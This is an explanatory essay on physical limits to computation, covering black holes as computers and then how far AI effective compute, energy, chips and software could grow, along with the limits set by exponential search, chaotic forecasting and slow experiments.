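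Physicists also think that black holes scramble information faster than anything else, spreading every input bit over the whole hole. Daniel Harlow and Patrick Hayden, and later Scott Aaronson, argued that unscrambling the radiation would be like breaking a code. Reading the answer could then take far more computation than the hole had performed. This is a serious objection to using a black hole as a computer, although it does not prove that every useful output would be unreadable.

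Reilly and Lloyd add a problem with errors. Over its lifetime, a hole performs a number of operations proportional to M⁴, but it can store only a number of bits proportional to M². It has nowhere to put the record of its errors unless their rate per operation is below about

(m/M)²,

where m is the Planck mass, 2.2 × 10^-8 kilogram. For a one-kilogram hole, this means at most about one error in 2 × 10^15 operations. A hole of 1,200 tonnes would need to be more than a trillion times as reliable. Reilly and Lloyd consider the problem physically intractable even for very small holes.

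Ordinary chips can achieve error rates much lower than the first of these, but they do so by using a great many electrons for each bit and losing energy at every switch. Nobody knows how to build similar protection against errors into a black hole.

It is also unclear whether anyone could program a black hole. Lloyd pointed out that almost any quantum system with controllable interactions can perform arbitrary computations, and he expected the unknown theory of quantum gravity to allow this too. That makes a computing black hole plausible in principle, but an operator would still need to know which arrangement of matter would produce which computation.

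### Many small holes or one large one

Dvali and Osmanov are more optimistic. They argue that any sufficiently advanced civilisation would end up using black holes as quantum computers. They compare black holes with other objects whose memory grows with surface area, which they call saturons. A saturon consists of particles held together by a force. The weaker the force, the more particles are needed to hold the object together, and the more information it can store. But when the force is as weak as gravity between the same particles, the object fits inside its own Schwarzschild radius. Any attempt to store more information than a black hole of the same size therefore produces a black hole.

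They also found that a hole with more memory takes longer to read. The more bits it holds, the less energy separates the two values of each bit, and a smaller energy difference takes longer to read. The memory grows as the square of the hole's mass, and the time to read it grows as the cube. A hole with a reading time of about one second would have a mass of roughly 1,200 tonnes and a radius of 2 × 10^-21 metre.

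| Arrangement | Memory | Time to read |
|---|---|---|
| One hole of 1,200 tonnes | 5.5 × 10^28 bits | 1 second |
| A thousand such holes | 5.5 × 10^31 bits | 1 second |
| One hole with the same total mass | 5.5 × 10^34 bits | About 30 years |

Dvali and Osmanov conclude that a black-hole computer would consist of many small black holes rather than a few big ones. The energy in one 1,200-tonne black hole equals all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in about a week. They suggest that astronomers could search for such computers by looking for the high-energy neutrinos these machines would emit.

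The argument is strongest if a civilisation cares most about compactness. Black holes of 1,200 tonnes store about 1/200 as many bits per kilogram as ordinary matter with one bit per nucleus. They also evaporate within a few seconds, so the civilisation would have to keep replacing them.

Making small black holes would be extremely difficult. A black hole as heavy as the Sun can form when about 10^57 neutrons gather within a few kilometres and collapse under their own weight. A small one cannot form this way, because the pressure of the matter is much stronger than its gravity. Making one the size of a neutron would require forcing about 10^38 neutrons into the space of one. Dvali and Osmanov expect builders to smash particles together instead. A collision between only two neutrons would need about 10^34 times the energy of a collision in the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator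 on Earth.

Dvali and Osmanov's account of the memory also casts doubt on Lloyd's estimate of the processing speed. Lloyd divided the hole's entire energy among its bits, whereas they assign only a tiny energy difference to each. By their formula, processing a stored bit in a one-kilogram hole takes at least about 10^-19 second, so the whole hole could process only about 3 × 10^35 bits per second, 15 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's figure. Settling the disagreement would take a theory of what a black hole's bits are and how they interact.

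### Black holes and the growth of complexity

Brown, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Complexity Equals Action*, took another approach to the computing speed of black holes. They conjectured that the growth of a black hole's interior corresponds to the rising complexity of its quantum state, where complexity is the smallest number of gates that can produce the state from a simple starting state. From outside, a new black hole soon seems to settle down, but in general relativity its interior keeps growing for an enormously long time.

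To calculate the rate, they used the action, a standard quantity in physics that they computed for a region of spacetime including the interior. They proposed that complexity equals the action divided by πħ. For a black hole without charge or spin, the complexity then eventually rises by

2Mc²/πħ

gates per second. This is exactly Lloyd's maximum for a mass M, so black holes would be the fastest computers in nature.

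Brown and colleagues chose the factor of π to match Lloyd's limit, so the exact agreement is less impressive than it looks. It is more interesting that the same factor works for uncharged holes of every size and in any number of dimensions, which was not true of an earlier version of the conjecture based on the volume of the interior. The new version also passed tests in which they disturbed the hole. When a small perturbation falls in, for example, the action and the expected complexity grow in the same way, including a brief delay while the perturbation spreads.

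All these calculations concern black holes in anti-de Sitter space, a model universe that curves differently from ours on large scales. Theorists use it because they can describe a black hole there as an ordinary quantum system without gravity. Large holes with nearly the maximum electric charge also appeared to exceed the limit. Brown and colleagues suggested that charged particles would gather around such a hole. If so, their calculation of its limit was based on the wrong lowest-energy state.

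Cottrell and Montero (2017), in *Complexity Is Simple!*, raised a more basic problem. Lloyd's limit depends on the assumption that each gate puts the computer in a state fully distinguishable from the one before. They found that if a large black hole applies its gates one after another, each gate can barely change the state, so the limit does not apply, for the same reason as in Jordan's designs. The assumption could hold for small holes under special conditions, or for large ones if enough gates act in parallel. Until someone identifies the gates, the conjecture cannot establish that black holes compute at the greatest possible speed.

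A black hole's rapidly growing complexity would not make it a useful computer either. A quantum system left to itself can pass through increasingly complicated states without solving any problem it was set. To use a black hole's speed, an operator would still have to choose its starting state and decode its radiation.

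## How far machine intelligence could rise before it meets these limits

The number of operations a machine performs is a poor guide to its ability, because better software can reach the same result with far fewer. Forecasters therefore often measure AI progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better software. A training method that needs a tenth of the usual computation raises effective compute tenfold. In early 2025, Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought estimated that effective compute could rise by more than 30 orders of magnitude before it met physical limits. They called their note rough and said they had limited confidence in its methods and conclusions.

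### An estimate in four parts

| Source of progress | Orders of magnitude | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 or 13 | Training becomes as efficient as human learning, then more efficient |
| Chips | 6 | Energy per operation falls to Landauer's bound |
| Energy on Earth | 5 | AI takes a larger share of a much larger supply |
| Energy from the Sun | 9 | Solar panels in space capture a billion times as much again |
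| Total | 32 or 33 | |

The note gives 12 for software and 32 in total. In the summary of a companion paper, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) put software at 13, which brings the total to 33. They also rounded the chip figure down from 6.5 and the figure for energy on Earth down from 5.5. Without that rounding, the total is 33 even with 12 for software.

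The steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If that relationship continued, an increase of 33 orders of magnitude would amount to 11 such steps. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, and at that pace the increase would take 33 years.

Davidson and colleagues think the pace of progress could eventually become a hundred times faster if AI systems took over the research. Getting there would take time, because training a new model takes about three months, replacing existing chips takes many months and building a chip factory takes years. They put the chance that progress would keep accelerating at about 50% if AI improved only its software, and at about 90% if it also designed and built the chips. These estimates leave out regulation and conflict. Distant physical limits would give progress more time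 to speed up.

### The software figure

The software figure starts from human learning. Davidson and colleagues estimated that a lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP, or 10^15 FLOP per second for about 30 years. They compared this with a GPT-6 that takes 10^29 FLOP to train, which assumes that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. "GPT-6" here means a size of training run, not a particular product. If one of its operations counts the same as one in a brain, the model would need 100,000 times as many as a person to learn as much. Better software could close that gap, which gives the first five orders of magnitude.

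Published estimates of real training runs are much smaller than the assumed 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI's figures imply about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, or 1/200 as much. If a model of that size already matched a top human expert, the gap to the brain would be 2.7 orders of magnitude instead of 5, and the software figure would fall from 12 to about 10. If it did not, nobody yet knows how much computation a human-level model takes, and 10^29 is a guess.

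The choice of 10^29 also causes some double counting. The chip and energy figures start from present hardware, while the software figure starts from a run 200 times as large as Grok 4's. If better chips and more energy supplied that 200-fold increase, about 2.3 orders of magnitude would appear in the total twice.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the other 4 to 10 orders of magnitude in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which considers how far software could surpass the brain. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them little. Evolution found the brain's methods by blind search under tight biological constraints, and people have to use language to share what they learn. Adding this range to the first five orders of magnitude gives a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

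If software could deliver all 12 orders of magnitude at the ability of the assumed GPT-6, training such a model would take 10^17 FLOP, which one Blackwell Ultra chip could perform in 20 seconds. It would take five and a half hours at the low end of the range and a fiftieth of a second at the high end. With the usual 20 tokens per parameter, 10^17 FLOP is enough to train a model with only 29 million parameters, and it is hard to believe that such a small model could hold an expert's knowledge. This does not refute the estimate, because future methods need not keep that ratio and their savings might be much greater for larger models. The software figure, which supplies more than a third of the total, is a judgement about algorithms and does not depend on any physical law.

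### Chips and energy

With realistic gate counts, the chip figure falls to about 5 orders of magnitude. CMOS could provide only about 2 of these, while reversible computing could provide more than 5.

Davidson and colleagues put AI chips' share of the world's electricity use at 0.1% to 0.3%. They allow this share to grow 100-fold, and humanity's total energy capture to grow 3,000-fold through solar power on Earth. Multiplying these two factors gives the energy figure of 300,000.

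The second factor is enormous. The world generates about 3.5 trillion watts of electricity on average. To generate 3,000 times as much, solar panels that are 20% efficient would need about 30% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Land covers 29% of the Earth's surface, so the panels would have to cover roughly all the land, or an equal area of sea, even before subtracting the light that clouds and air absorb.

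The solar figure is cautious by comparison. If AI now uses 0.2% of the world's electricity, it draws about 7 billion watts. Multiplying this by 300,000 and then by a billion gives 2.1 × 10^24 watts, less than 1% of the Sun's output. Using the Sun's whole output for AI would add about two more orders of magnitude.

Multiplying the factors assumes that one AI system could benefit from all of them. But because of signal delays in a swarm around the Sun, most of the last nine orders of magnitude would go into running many separate systems.

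### What a brain does on 20 watts

The human brain, which thinks on about 20 watts, provides a check on these figures. At its temperature of 310 kelvin, Landauer's bound is 3.0 × 10^-21 joule per bit erased, so that power would allow at most 6.7 × 10^21 erasures per second.

How much the brain computes is much less certain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. One of his methods, based on the signals between brain cells, gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17. He thought there was a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21.

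| FLOP per second to match the brain | FLOP per joule at 20 watts | Efficiency relative to Blackwell Ultra (8-bit) | Erasures per FLOP that 20 watts could pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | One seventh | 670 million |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 14 times | 6.7 million |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 1,400 times | 67,000 |
| 10^21 | 5 × 10^19 | 14 million times | 6.7 |

A digital multiplier erases about 240 bits per FLOP. At Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing speed, the brain uses enough energy per FLOP to erase 28,000 times as many bits, so it is far from Landauer's bound. It would come close only at 10^21 FLOP per second, and it would then almost certainly have to compute reversibly.

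Counting chemical reactions gives much larger numbers. Reilly and Lloyd count each bond that forms or breaks in a living cell as an operation, and estimate 10^20 to 10^22 operations per second in a human body that uses 100 watts. But these reactions copy DNA and keep cells alive throughout the body, so the estimate measures how much chemistry the energy supports rather than how much computation thinking takes.

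In a forum comment, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers wrote that the brain, at about 20 watts, reaches a density of computation many orders of magnitude beyond any classical computer that people will ever design. He argued that silicon packed that densely would overheat and that nobody could manufacture it. Whether he is right about energy depends on which row of the table is correct. The CMOS limit from Ho and colleagues, adjusted to 8 bits, is about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, 20 watts would power 24 brains' worth of computation at Carlsmith's central figure but only a quarter of a brain's worth at 10^17 FLOP per second. These figures don't settle his point about manufacturing, because a chip could match the brain's efficiency and still take up much more space.

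### Does energy rule out superintelligence?

Stiefel and Coggan, in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that energy use limits how far machine intelligence can rise. They reason that a superintelligent machine would have to outperform a large population of people, using chips that are orders of magnitude less efficient than brains. Multiplying these two factors, they estimate that the machine would need more energy than industrial society has available. They call their formula the Erasi equation, short for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence".

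The conclusion depends heavily on how much computation it takes to match one brain. Suppose a machine must do the work of a million people on chips as efficient as Blackwell Ultra. At 10^15 FLOP per second for each person, it needs 280 million watts, well below the gigawatt that some companies plan for a single campus. At 10^17, it needs 28 billion watts, which would require a huge project but is less than 1% of the world's electricity. At 10^21, it needs about 80 times all the electricity the world generates. The argument works only near the top of Carlsmith's range, or for a population far larger than a million.

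Stiefel and Coggan's argument also extrapolates from present chips. They acknowledge this by limiting their claim to current computer architectures and suggesting that imitating biology could get around the limit. The limit is therefore an engineering problem, despite the word "hard" in their paper's title.

In a similar dispute, a commenter on *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* questions whether one euro per 10^22 FLOP is a fundamental limit, because the figure relies on present technology. The commenter adds that an exceptionally able human mind takes at most 3 megawatt-hours to train, about what a 20-watt brain uses in 17 years. The assumed GPT-6 run would take 7.7 million megawatt-hours on Blackwell Ultra chips at peak efficiency. Present training may therefore be very inefficient, and the brain shows that physics allows something far better. Even so, the GPT-6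 run would use only about a four-thousandth of the electricity the world generates in a year.

### Dettmers's case that hardware has stopped improving

In December 2025, Dettmers argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that progress would end much sooner and for a different reason. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do everything a person can, including physical work.

His argument begins with the movement of data. To compute something useful, a chip has to gather information from distant places and combine it. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but help much less with moving data, so designers have had to devote almost all of a chip's area to memory. They could easily add more arithmetic circuits, but the memory could not supply those circuits with data.

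Dettmers then claims that GPUs reached their best performance for the price around 2018. He says manufacturers have since relied on one-time improvements, such as faster memory and the change from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. He thinks these improvements are now exhausted, and that better ways of connecting chips within a data centre will run out by about 2027.

Steady improvement in AI takes exponentially more computation. As long as chips also improved exponentially, companies could pay for it with budgets that grew roughly linearly. Without better chips, budgets have to grow exponentially. Dettmers therefore concluded that only one or two more years of scaling were feasible.

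Memory already limits how fast NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GPU can run, and numerical precision cannot fall much further. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that gains in GPU performance have generally come with higher prices and greater energy use, unlike the gains of ordinary processors in the late twentieth century.

The computer scientist Dan Fu replied that the chips already in use have much spare capacity. His employer, Together AI, reported in *Research POV* (2025) that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that models in daily use often use less than 10%. Fu also expects gains from training with 4-bit numbers and from clusters of more than 100,000 new GPUs, which had not yet produced any models. Fu and Dettmers debated the question on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers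 again stressed the movement of data between memory and processor.

Fu's figures allow a rough estimate of the spare capacity. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would give a factor of five, although no real program gets that far. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* claims that its 4-bit format trains a large model 1.9 times as fast as 8-bit numbers. Together, these gains come to less than a factor of ten. Davidson and colleagues cite growth of 4.2-fold a year in training computation, which would use up the spare capacity in about a year and a half. Fu shows that Dettmers declared the end too early, but Fu's numbers do not remove the problem of rising costs.

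A stronger reply is that Dettmers treats the limits of a particular design as limits of physics. Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS alone could still become roughly 200 times more energy efficient. Chips have kept improving since the H100, though slowly. The barrier between memory and processor exists because manufacturers build them as separate parts.

Dettmers also compares machines with human brains. He thinks our brains cannot grow any larger because a pregnant woman could not absorb enough food to support both her own bigger brain and her baby's, a constraint that data centres do not have. His forecast of one or two years runs to the end of 2027, so the next generation of training runs will test it.

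### What more training buys

Dettmers and his critics agree that returns to computation diminish. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by recording how well models of different sizes predict text. The average error has a minimum, because nobody can predict text perfectly. With the best balance between model size and training text, their fitted formula implies that the error above this minimum falls roughly as

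C^(−0.15),

where C is the training computation. Ten times as much computation removes 29% of the remaining error, and halving the error takes about a hundred times as much. A thousandfold increase, the size of one GPT step, leaves about a third. If the rule held over 33 orders of magnitude, about one part in 90,000 would remain.

However, prediction error does not directly measure intelligence. Most words in a text are easy to guess, so a small drop in the average error can hide a large improvement on the few words that depend on a correct calculation or a long argument. The estimate of 11 GPT steps rests on the assumption that each further thousandfold increase brings as much new ability as the last, and the evidence for this covers only two steps.

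Recent experience suggests that increasing size alone is an expensive way to improve a model. OpenAI released a very large model in February 2025, marked it for withdrawal two months later and shut it down in July (Lockwood, 2026, *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*). The company may have found it too costly to run, so the shutdown does not show that the model was no better.

Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* describes a paper by the computer scientist Sara Hooker on small models that outperform much larger, older ones. Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon, with 180 billion. Parameter counts exaggerate the difference between such models, because developers often train small models on far more text, but better data and methods clearly made up for a good deal of size.

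Computation can also go into thinking about each problem instead of training. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who found that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about a hand improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker suits this approach unusually well because its rules are fixed and the program can calculate the consequences of each move. The article adds that such gains matter less if the thinking is very expensive, and that OpenAI published a chart of its results without the absolute amounts of computation.

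### Searches that grow exponentially

For some problems, even 33 orders of magnitude achieve little. Suppose a problem consists of a series of yes-or-no choices, and the only way to solve it is to try every combination. Each extra choice doubles the work. Since

2^110 ≈ 1.3 × 10^33,

a machine with 10^33 times as much computing power could handle only about 110 more choices in the same time. In a game with 35 possible moves at each turn, it could look about 21 moves further ahead.

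Raye argues in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that for many practical tasks, including scheduling and planning, the number of possible answers grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that no method can solve the hardest of these problems quickly in every case. If they are right, this limit applies to any intelligence, however advanced.

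But few people need to solve the worst cases by trying every answer. In 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. The number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits, but their program could use patterns in the problem to rule out vast numbers of them at once without examining them. When a problem has such patterns, a better method helps far more than a faster computer. A well-made secret key has no such patterns, so the 110 choices are a realistic measure of how much the extra computation would help in finding one.

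### Forecasts and experiments

In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements twice as precise extend the forecast by two days, and measurements 10^33 times as precise extend it by about 220 days.

More computing power does not provide those measurements. A weather model divides the air into a grid of points. Halving the spacing takes about 16 times the work, because the model has eight times as many points and needs twice as many time steps. A 10^33-fold increase in computing power would allow 27 halvings, enough to reduce a spacing of 10 kilometres to less than a tenth of a millimetre, but someone would still have to measure the wind and temperature at every point. If each halving also halved the error, the forecast would reach 54 days further. The real gain would be smaller. In 1969 the meteorologist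 Edward Lorenz argued that errors grow faster at small scales, so each refinement adds less time than the one before and the total range may be finite.

Raye applies the same reasoning to ecosystems and economies. This reasoning implies tighter limits on long-range prediction than on control. A driver cannot predict every gust of wind on a journey but can correct the steering after each one, and a faster, better-informed machine could make such corrections sooner.

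Some knowledge also requires experiments. Records may show that people who take a certain vitamin are healthier, but that could be because the vitamin works or because healthy people like taking vitamins. Raye cites results by the computer scientist Judea Pearl showing that no amount of observation can answer some questions of this kind. Someone has to intervene, for instance by giving the vitamin to people chosen at random, and then wait for the results.

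Waiting for results limits the benefit of faster thought, just as serial work limits the benefit of extra processors. If a research programme takes eight years of thinking and two years of waiting, an infinitely fast thinker would still need two years to finish it. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. Better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments, and many can run at the same time, but an experiment that depends on another's result has to wait for it.

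Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* accepts as plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated AI research. But it doubts that enough brilliant AI workers could produce radically new technology within a couple of years, because a shortage of such workers may not be the main obstacle.

### Why small gains can matter greatly

More computation can still have large effects on the world when its returns are diminishing. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a machine that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task 37% of the time. Raising the success rate per step to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, raises the completion rate to 90%. For a task with 1,000 steps, the same gain raises the completion rate from almost zero to 37%.

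Repeated competition also magnifies small advantages. A trader or general with a 55% chance of winning each encounter has about an 84% chance of winning the majority of 101 independent encounters. If each victory also brings more resources for the next encounter, the advantage grows further.

Human history may offer a larger example. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, or half an order of magnitude, but only humans build cities. Humans also had language, which let them pass on what they learned. A small change in ability can have enormous consequences if it makes something like language possible, and no scaling law for prediction error would let us predict where such a change lies.

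Extra computing power can also be used to run more copies of a mind rather than a better one. A cluster able to perform 10^29 FLOP in three months would have enough power for about 13 million brains at 10^15 FLOP per second each. Copies could immediately share what they learned and work without rest. They would still have to wait for experiments, and 13 million might be no faster than one on a problem with many steps that each depend on the last.

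Raye expects large gains despite the limits he lists. He thinks better use of the computers already on Earth could produce vast amounts of new knowledge, partly by connecting fields that no single person has time to master. He also thinks a machine could easily avoid fatigue, motivated reasoning and the small working memory of humans. These gains would not require an improvement of 33 orders of magnitude or any progress towards Landauer's bound.
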